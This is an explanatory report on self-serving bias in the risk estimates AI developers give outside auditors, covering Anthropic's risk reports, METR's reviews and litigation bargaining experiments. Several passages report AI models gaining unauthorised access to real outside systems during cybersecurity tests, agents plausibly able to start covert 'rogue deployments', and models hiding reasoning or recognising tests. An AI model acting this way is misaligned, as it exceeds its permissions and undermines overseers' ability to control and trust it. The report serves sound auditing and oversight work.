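# Reducing self-serving bias in the risk estimates that AI developers give to external auditors

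## What do AI developers tell outside reviewers about risk, and how can self-interest distort it?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish their own risk estimates, which state, in numbers or in words such as "very low", how likely or how severe some harm from those systems is. A developer argues for its estimate in a risk report, and external auditors, who work outside the company but often have access to confidential evidence, check the report's claims. The developer benefits from a low estimate, which helps it release a product, train the next one and reassure investors. Some of the resulting distortion may be deliberate, and some may come from people who sincerely believe what they write. One proposed remedy for the sincere kind is to ask the developer to predict how a neutral judge would rule on the same evidence.

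### A grade of "very low"

In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, graded the risk from automated research and development as "very low". This edition was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the most severe risks. A model that could do research by itself might speed up technical fields so sharply that it upsets the balance of power between nations, or might lead to catastrophe if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and judged that it could carry out long software tasks to a high standard but was far from fully automating the work that research requires.

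METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined how Anthropic had reached the grade. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models scored too near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the tests to show the limits of their ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and inferred that the risk of this model, or any less capable one, automating research was very low.

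The title page of the February report names the company but no individual. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues signed an earlier trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as its authors. Two other employees signed an internal review of it, and METR wrote an independent one. Anthropic (2025) showed both groups of reviewers the passages it withheld from the public, and edited the text further after their comments. The February report also changed after outsiders had read it. METR (2026) issued two versions of its review, and wrote the later one expecting amendments to the public text.

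Anthropic graded the risk low in each of its priority categories and concluded from this that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original version 3.0 of the policy gave veto points over big advances in capability to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are all part of the company's own governance. Two critics of the company, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put the proceeds of its share offering that November at more than $81 billion, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sum indicates the size of Anthropic's financial interest in a low risk estimate, but it doesn't show that this interest affected any particular grade.

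### The forms an estimate takes

Most of the estimates in these reports are verbal grades. In February, Anthropic graded the risk of sabotage by its own models, and of their help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, as "very low but not negligible". It graded novel weapons of that kind as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Verbal grades suit a subject where nobody has good frequencies to count, but readers can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, which is an enormous difference for a catastrophe. In August, the company raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings (harm from models that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic repeated the new grade in the document that accompanied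 its Claude Fable 5.1 model, and attributed it to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these grades how much the estimated risk rose.

A grade also depends on what the risk is compared with. In February, Anthropic committed to considering both the "marginal" risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could honestly call its marginal risk low even if the absolute risk was high.

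A threshold finding is a narrower statement of whether a model has reached some capability that the developer described beforehand, usually so that reaching it triggers further precautions. A very capable model may still pose little risk if safeguards limit the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The developer also writes the threshold. Anthropic reworded two of its own for the August report, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the new one for novel biological weapons narrower than the old one, because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise.

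Staff surveys are evidence for an estimate, not estimates themselves, though in February the conclusion rested almost entirely on one survey. Employees who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark captures, but sixteen is a small sample. Even if all sixteen had answered "no" to a question and were a random sample of suitable staff, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 17% of such staff answering "yes". A larger sample would narrow that range but would not correct a bias that all the employees share.

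The remaining form is a probability, such as a 2% chance of a given harm within a year. Two people who state probabilities can see exactly how much they disagree, and an auditor can compare many forecasts with what happened. In its February discussion of sabotage, Anthropic quantified the size of the harm, giving the example of an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But it described how likely models were to do such harm in different circumstances only with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "highly plausible".

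### Where judgment enters

A developer's risk grade can reflect only the evidence that someone chose to gather. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon content had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the setting that turned the filters off also kept their alerts out of the logs, so the gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic discovered it only after the February report. Anthropic then had a Claude model review the old exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 of them, nearly all from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate tests of the system, and a manual check of the other 62 found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic still raised its risk grade for these weapons to "low but not negligible" because it judged that other undiscovered problems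 of the same kind had become more likely.

A developer can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling material for METR found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. That report could not have accounted for the incident, which had not yet been discovered.

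Self-interest has more room to distort how a developer interprets an incident. In all four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet. The break-ins may show that Claude believed its instructions, or that it pursues a target without checking whose system it is attacking. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and had later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled it better. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the letter's writers were shading the truth or found the explanation that suited the company more convincing.

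Combining the evidence into a final grade requires a further judgment. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment of which it was unaware. Four claims support that one, each with the weaker grade "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether four weaker grades justify a stronger one depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of evidence divides the odds of hidden misalignment by four. If the four lines are independent, together they divide the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. But if all four fail whenever a model can conceal what it is doing, the true figure may be little better than 4. Anthropic acknowledged, as thezvi notes, that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. The report's writer decides how much weight to give that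 dependence.

According to thezvi, the claims in the August report pointed to a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution. That choice went against the company's interest, but less careful writers could have used the same discretion to favor the company.

### Sincere error and deliberate understatement

Self-serving bias is a sincere error of judgment that favours the person judging. Strategic misstatement is knowingly reporting something other than what one believes. Suppose two employees at rival companies, Ana and Ben, assess the same ambiguous test transcripts, and a reader with no stake would put the risk at 5%. Ana has worked towards the release for a year. She reads each odd transcript as harmless confusion in the model, comes to believe that the risk is 1%, and reports 1%. Ben believes that the risk is 5% but reports 1% because the launch is next week. An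 auditor who sees only the number cannot tell whether it reflects bias or misstatement.

Yet the auditor ought to treat them differently. Ana is already honest, so urging her to be honest won't help; she needs a procedure that changes how she weighs the transcripts. Ben already weighs them correctly, so a better procedure for thinking wouldn't help him. He might respond to a penalty for false statements, or to knowing that the auditor will read the transcripts and interview his colleagues. In the case of the bioweapon filters, the February estimate was too low at least partly because its writers lacked a fact, which a neutral judge reading only the same incomplete file would also have lacked. A better search would address that problem.

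In August, Anthropic came close to testing for the difference when it had its Claude Mythos 5 model review the misalignment section before publication. The model had access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and took 24 minutes. In Clubic's account, it found no claim it thought was knowingly false, but it judged one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. The passage cited a mechanism for excluding certain data from training, which the review said had failed repeatedly for one body of alignment research. If the review was right, the passage looks more like Ana's error than Ben's, though it could also be a simple oversight. The model's judgment of the authors' honesty is weak evidence, because it is Anthropic's own product and was one of the models being assessed.

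The people who write these documents can be under pressure even if no one gives them an order. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his statement that the root of the problem is culture, which lies deeper than specific rules or laws. His complaint does not show which of the two kinds of distortion, if either, affected the estimates.

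### What an external auditor does

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the auditing of frontier AI (the most capable systems) as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. They also require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want such audits so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Much existing work falls short of this definition. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. This report therefore calls them reviewers rather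 than auditors. For its November review, METR also had extensive non-public data, which made the review closer to an audit.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two activities that are often both called auditing. Some outsiders produce new facts by testing a model for dangerous capabilities or trying to break through a company's security. Others assess whether the evidence a company supplies supports its conclusion, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. Shlegeris thinks the skills differ enough that one organisation need not do both, and he finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often conflate them. He also suspects that in the period of greatest danger, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest.

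If he is right about that, most auditors will arrive after the developer has chosen much of the evidence. They can dispute an interpretation or a grade, but they will struggle to notice missing evidence. When an auditor relies on confidential facts and publishes only the conclusion, the public must trust the auditor's judgment as well as the developer's. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation.

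Auditors also cannot yet rule out a determined deceiver. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors today therefore have to allow for deception like Ben's, whatever is done about Ana.

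The neutral-judge method is meant for Ana. The auditor asks the developer to predict what a person or panel with no stake in the outcome would rule after reading the same evidence, and records that prediction beside the developer's own estimate. This is meant to make developers give more weight to the evidence against them than they do when defending their own estimate.

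## How do developers' estimates compare with outside reviewers' findings?

An auditor who suspects self-serving bias in a developer's risk estimate can start by comparing the estimate with the judgment of an outside reviewer who has read much of the same evidence. METR published reviews of Anthropic's reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time, it accepted the company's risk grade but objected to much of the reasoning behind it. In the May review, METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed with the grade if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

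All three reviews use much the same scheme, which first appeared in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each main claim, the reviewers judge whether the company has explained its evidence, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether they agree with it. They then sort their objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about some claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. The reviewers raised no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

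### Same grade, weaker argument

The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic graded the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, as "very low, but not completely negligible". METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from the company's misalignment tests, and the evidence behind the company's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced a capability relevant to the thresholds. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, and it found no substantial inconsistency between that employee's beliefs and what the company had told it.

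One of Anthropic's answers changed when METR asked for details. The company had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the text poorer evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Its first answer had favoured the company, which is consistent with self-serving bias. But ordinary carelessness could have produced the same answer, and Anthropic's own staff found the evidence against it and passed it on.

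METR agreed that the risk was very low. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims supporting that estimate, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Both the report and the review went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had settled some earlier ones by answering questions rather than by editing, so the drop is not an exact count of repairs. Still, someone who reads only the published documents sees much less disagreement than the two sides began with.

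The second report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again graded the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". METR's reviewers agreed with this grade in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). They had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had described eight pathways by which a model might commit sabotage. The reviewers agreed that five contributed little risk and "mostly" agreed about the other three. They were "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

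METR's first main objection was that good behaviour in artificial test scenarios is weak reassurance, because a model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave differently in it. The second was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. A smaller objection, more directly relevant to bias, was that Anthropic had never indicated how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to count against the claim that it had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, two honest people can read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions.

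Confidential information from Anthropic made METR's reviewers less worried about some risks and more worried about others. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told the reviewers that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then checked by hand that these tasks did not look more worrying than the rest. That and other details led the reviewers to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also told them that one of its experiments had faults in its method. The published result had made Opus 4.6 look markedly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and the true performance was probably lower. The reviewers became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered faults. This error had made the model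 look more dangerous, which is the opposite of what self-serving bias would tend to do.

After seeing a draft of the review, Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. The grade also depended on evidence from outside both versions of the report. METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it first wrote the report.

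### The survey behind the grade

Anthropic's "very low" grade for automated research rested on the premise that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, which the company treats as an early proxy for other fields. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the premise and the final grade, but they were "uncertain" whether the premise was enough to consider the risk low. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. The reviewers also wanted an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, although they thought this was probably true.

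METR therefore based its "very low" estimate partly on evidence from outside Anthropic. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also given the reviewers an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from the staff survey. This material gave them further reason to think the risk was low, but they still needed the outside evidence to call it very low.

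Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%. So even 16 honest answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in their own percentage.

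Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. METR noted in March that three of them called such a replacement likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. While answering questions for the May review, however, the company disclosed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one, and classed this as a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up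 and one did not directly answer.

One answer in sixteen barely changes the result, but how it came to light shows how much a reviewer depends on the developer. In March, METR criticised Anthropic for writing that "0 of 16" participants believed in such a replacement, because the phrase hid the first round of answers. But METR did not yet have all the facts, and it repeated the mistake by writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones.

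The follow-up itself may have lowered the count. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to believe that the pressure was strong in this case, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Following up on only some answers can also distort a survey without any pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of 16 employees believe the model could do the job and 13 don't. Two people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer, so the form shows three "yes" answers, which happens to be the right total. If the company questions only the people who answered "yes", the two who misread the question correct themselves and the total falls to one. Both corrections are accurate, but the survey now understates how many employees are worried. Someone like Ana could follow up this way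 in good faith, because an alarming answer looks more like a mistake worth checking than a reassuring one does.

The wording of the survey may have pushed answers the same way. Its title referred to ASL-4, a tier of stricter safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and employees read in the first line that their answers were a main input to ruling that tier in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed the framing, the follow-up and the sample size as minor issues. It classed the coarse answer scale as a significant issue, along with its doubt that employees could give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

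These labels partly reflect what the reviewers knew from other sources. Without that outside evidence, METR would likely have asked for much more information and classed some issues as critical if the answers had not reassured it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer and to restore the word "modest" to its account of tool improvements, so it removed both objections from its updated review. The grade stayed at "very low".

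### Can people judge what AI does for their work?

METR's doubt about calibration comes from an experiment its own staff ran a year earlier. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their own working times.

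The researchers defined the effect of AI as the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI. Outside specialists were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts a 38% reduction.

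The experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been slight. Becker and colleagues also warned that they had studied experienced people on large, demanding projects, and that the results did not show AI to be useless elsewhere. There is stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect, since even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they thought they had just experienced.

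The tools have since improved, but a second experiment gave less usable results. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. The estimate was −18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the newcomers, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from joining. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early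 2025, but it can't tell how much. Without a trustworthy measurement, nobody can check whether programmers' beliefs about their speed have become more accurate.

The programmers in the first experiment overrated AI. If Anthropic's employees had overrated Opus 4.6 in the same way, their survey answers would have made the risk look higher than it was. The experiment is therefore a good reason to give employees' beliefs less weight, which is how METR used it, but not evidence that their errors favour the company. The questions were also different. The programmers estimated the time saved on work they had just done, while Anthropic's employees had to imagine what a model could do in three months with better tools. METR was especially sceptical of the second kind of judgment when people had spent little time with the model.

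METR criticized the design of Anthropic's survey and how heavily Anthropic relied on the answers, but still uses surveys itself. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers about AI, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers (METR, 2026). It asked mainly how much more value they were creating, because people might use AI to quickly build things they would otherwise never have built, and the time "saved" on such work is a poor measure of the benefit.

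### From "very low" to "low"

The reviews changed Anthropic's arguments but not its grades. Axios reported that the company raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. The new report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

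METR's agreement in March looks less reassuring in hindsight. Its reviewers based some of their confidence on the lack of major incidents since the release of Opus 4.6, but nobody yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of that model. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But a reviewer who relies on the same incomplete record as the developer is unlikely to notice what is missing from it.

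The increase doesn't prove that the February grade was biased. An estimate can be reasonable given the available evidence and still rise when new evidence arrives. The August report also covered more capable models, including the unreleased "Model 2", which thezvi describes as somewhat stronger than Claude Mythos 5, so some of the increase could reflect a real change in risk. A stronger sign of bias would be a long series of grades that needed raising much more often than lowering.

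Thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. The report still had outside readers: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes for the misalignment section, and METR for the section on automated research. Comparing only the grades would leave out METR's view that the models may have crossed the early warning threshold, which is meant to alert the company before the risk becomes high.

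### What reviewers see and what they can publish

Reviewers sometimes have much less information than METR had. In September 2026, outside researchers used only published evidence to assess Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have this ability, but objected that the finding depended heavily on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemical weapons. They also estimated that human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

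These researchers were also troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of this finding, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomous action. Their review led to no published revision that could be compared with the changes METR obtained. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than METR's, because they could only test whether the published evidence supported the conclusion. METR was also able to find out, by asking about the survey, whether the company had left out something important.

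METR also assessed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR made its own assessment rather than reviewing the companies' estimates, so the report doesn't show how OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's estimates differ from a reviewer's. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

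In the assessment, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. In the same period, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. Both judgments can be correct, because a small rogue deployment need not lead to a catastrophe. An auditor who treated the difference between the first judgment and Anthropic's estimate as bias would be comparing answers to different questions.

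Counts of how often reviewers agree with developers are hard to interpret because companies can control which reviews are published. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's March and May reviews. If it had vetoed a hostile review, the published reviews would have looked more favourable than the full set. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained its models, and reported no redactions to the May review. It wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

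The four companies in the joint assessment had no right to approve the final report, but they could withhold confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected some of its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each such choice can be sensible on its own, but together they can make the published report somewhat more favorable to the companies. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the company's cybersecurity incidents, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether it would publish METR's findings in full.

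The reviews don't by themselves show that Anthropic was biased, even though most of METR's objections were that it had been too confident about safety. An unbiased company should make errors in both directions, but METR was looking for overconfidence and had little reason to write up every place where Anthropic was too cautious. The faulty experiment on side tasks erred toward caution, and the reviewers learned of it only because Anthropic told them. An auditor would have to search equally hard for both kinds of error to learn whether they lean one way.

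METR also knew Anthropic's grade before it gave its own verdict, which may have pulled its judgment towards the company's. It used the company's words too, and agreement on "very low" doesn't show that the two had similar probabilities in mind. To measure the gap properly, an auditor would have to give both sides the same file and question, and have each write down a probability before seeing the other's.

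## Do opposing parties agree when asked to predict a neutral judge's ruling?

Researchers in law and economics have made this comparison since the early 1990s, using the two sides of a lawsuit instead of a company and its reviewer. They give a plaintiff and a defendant the same file, tell them a judge has already ruled on it, and ask each to privately predict the award. Plaintiffs predict larger awards than defendants do, even when the researchers reward accuracy.

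### The accident case

The best-known experiments use the same dispute, adapted from a real Texas case, in which a motorcycle and a car collide and the motorcyclist sues the driver for $100,000. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) began the series, and members of the same group later reused the basic design.

The researchers put participants in pairs and decide at random who plays the plaintiff. Both players read the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports, and each knows the other has the same pages. They learn that a judge in Texas has read the material and chosen an award between nothing and $100,000. The players don't find out until the end that the judge chose $30,560. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, explains that the researchers used this judge's award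 rather than the one from the original lawsuit so that players would not suspect them of having picked the case for its verdict.

Before bargaining, each player writes down what they think a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement, and then their best guess of the judge's award, called the predicted ruling. Neither player sees the other's answers. The prediction gap is the plaintiff's predicted ruling minus the defendant's. In the 1995 version, players earned a $1 bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the true award of $30,560.

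The players then have 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of five minutes. They talk face to face, and at the end of each round the defendant submits an offer and the plaintiff submits a demand at the same time. If the offer is higher than the demand, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise each pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If the sixth round fails, the judge's award takes effect. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash and that each defendant began with $10. A settlement of $40,000 therefore moved $4 from the defendant to the plaintiff. If the pair never settled, the defendant paid the plaintiff about $3.06 and each lost $2.50 in fees.

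There are good reasons to expect people to be more objective when they predict the judge's ruling than when they say what is fair. Nobody can prove a plaintiff wrong about what is fair, but the judge chose a specific figure, so the researchers can measure how far off each prediction is and pay players for close ones. A plaintiff who feels entitled to $60,000 can also admit that the judge probably awarded less. And because the prediction stays private, a player gains nothing in the bargaining by inflating it.

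But the question doesn't change how a player reads the file. If a plaintiff finds the witnesses who favour the driver unconvincing, he will expect that the judge did too. He then predicts a high award in good faith, as Ana would.

### How far apart the predictions were

The participants in the 1993 experiment were undergraduates and law students at two universities. Both their predictions and their judgments of fairness favoured their own side, and the size of the bias strongly predicted which pairs would fail to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reported in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs' average prediction in their group's earlier experiments was almost twice that of defendants.

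Their own experiment used the same case with 98 business students from Chicago and Pennsylvania, who earned points towards their grade in a negotiation class. Of the 49 pairs, 26 read the file, made their predictions and bargained. The other 23 first listed the weaknesses of their own case, a remedy that the next section examines. Among the 26 ordinary pairs, the average prediction gap was $21,783, more than a fifth of the sum in dispute. The standard error was $3,956 (95% confidence interval roughly $14,000 to $30,000). These students too had an incentive to predict accurately. Of these 26 pairs, 35% failed to settle.

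Two careful readers can make different guesses about an uncertain award, so disagreement alone would not be evidence of bias. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's influential 1984 theory of litigation assumes that such errors are random and average out to zero. If that were true, the defendant would guess higher about as often as the plaintiff. But in the large majority of the 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiff guessed higher. Because roles were assigned at random, the role must have affected the predictions.

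The prediction gap doesn't show which side is wrong. If plaintiffs predicted $52,000 on average and defendants $30,000 (both invented numbers), the gap would be $22,000, and the plaintiffs' error would account for nearly all of it, because the judge awarded $30,560. If the averages were $42,000 and $20,000, the gap would be the same, but the two sides would share the error almost equally. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs each side's signed error, which is the predicted ruling minus the actual one. Similarly, an AI auditor who knew only that a company and its critics had made different predictions couldn't tell which side was wrong.

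The dollar figures may also exaggerate how much the players' beliefs differed. The $1 bonus rewarded only guesses within $5,000 of the award, so the best strategy was to guess the middle of the $10,000 range that seemed most likely to contain it. Suppose two players both expect an award of either about $20,000 or about $60,000, but one gives the larger award a 45% chance and the other gives it 55%. Their best guesses are $40,000 apart, but the averages they expect are $38,000 and $42,000, only $4,000 apart. The bonus rule could therefore widen the gap between players who nearly agree, but it can't explain why the plaintiff so often guessed higher.

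### Why the gap matters for settlement

Litigation theory gives a condition for when two people who care only about money can settle. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P, the defendant expects an award of D, and each will pay a further C in legal costs if they don't settle. The plaintiff gains from any settlement above P − C, and the defendant gains from any settlement below D + C. Both can gain only if P − C is less than D + C, or equivalently, if P − D is less than 2C. Landeo traces this result to a 1982 model by Steven Shavell, in which a trial occurs when P − D is at least as large as the combined legal costs.

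In the accident case, a pair who never settle pay $25,000 each, so they can save up to $50,000 between them by settling. The average gap of $21,783 between the two sides' predictions leaves plenty of room for a deal at first, but each failed round uses up $10,000 of the possible savings. By the start of the fourth round, 15 minutes in, only $20,000 remains. That is less than the average gap, so a pair who have held out for better terms may find that no settlement looks worthwhile to both of them.

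The results of *Creating Convergence* broadly fit this pattern. Across all 49 pairs, including those who had listed weaknesses, the average gap was $6,562 among the pairs who settled and $41,800 among the ten who did not. Even $41,800 is less than the $50,000 a pair could have saved by settling at once, so money alone doesn't explain why these players held out. They may have wanted a settlement they considered fair, which participants in the 1993 experiment seemed to care about more than maximising their expected winnings.

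Wide gaps between the two sides' predictions are linked to failed bargaining but may not cause it. A stubborn player might both predict a high award and refuse to compromise.

### What happens when people learn their role later

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) varied when players learned their role, to test whether knowing it caused the bias. The participants were public policy and law students. In one condition, as before, players learned their role, read the file, made their predictions and then bargained. In the other, they read the file and wrote down both judgments first, and learned their role only just before bargaining.

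Among players who knew their role from the start, the gaps between opposing sides' predictions of the award and between their views of a fair settlement were both significantly greater than zero. These players also failed to settle more often than those who learned their role later, and took longer when they did settle. The researchers decided when players learned their role, so a difference in stubbornness between the two groups is unlikely to explain the results.

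The narrower prediction gap in the late-role condition is expected, because those players guessed before they had a side and only chance could separate the future plaintiffs from the future defendants. Their bargaining is more informative, because they reached agreement more easily than the other group even though they had as much money at stake once they knew their roles. Having a stake while bargaining was therefore not enough to produce the same rate of failure to agree.

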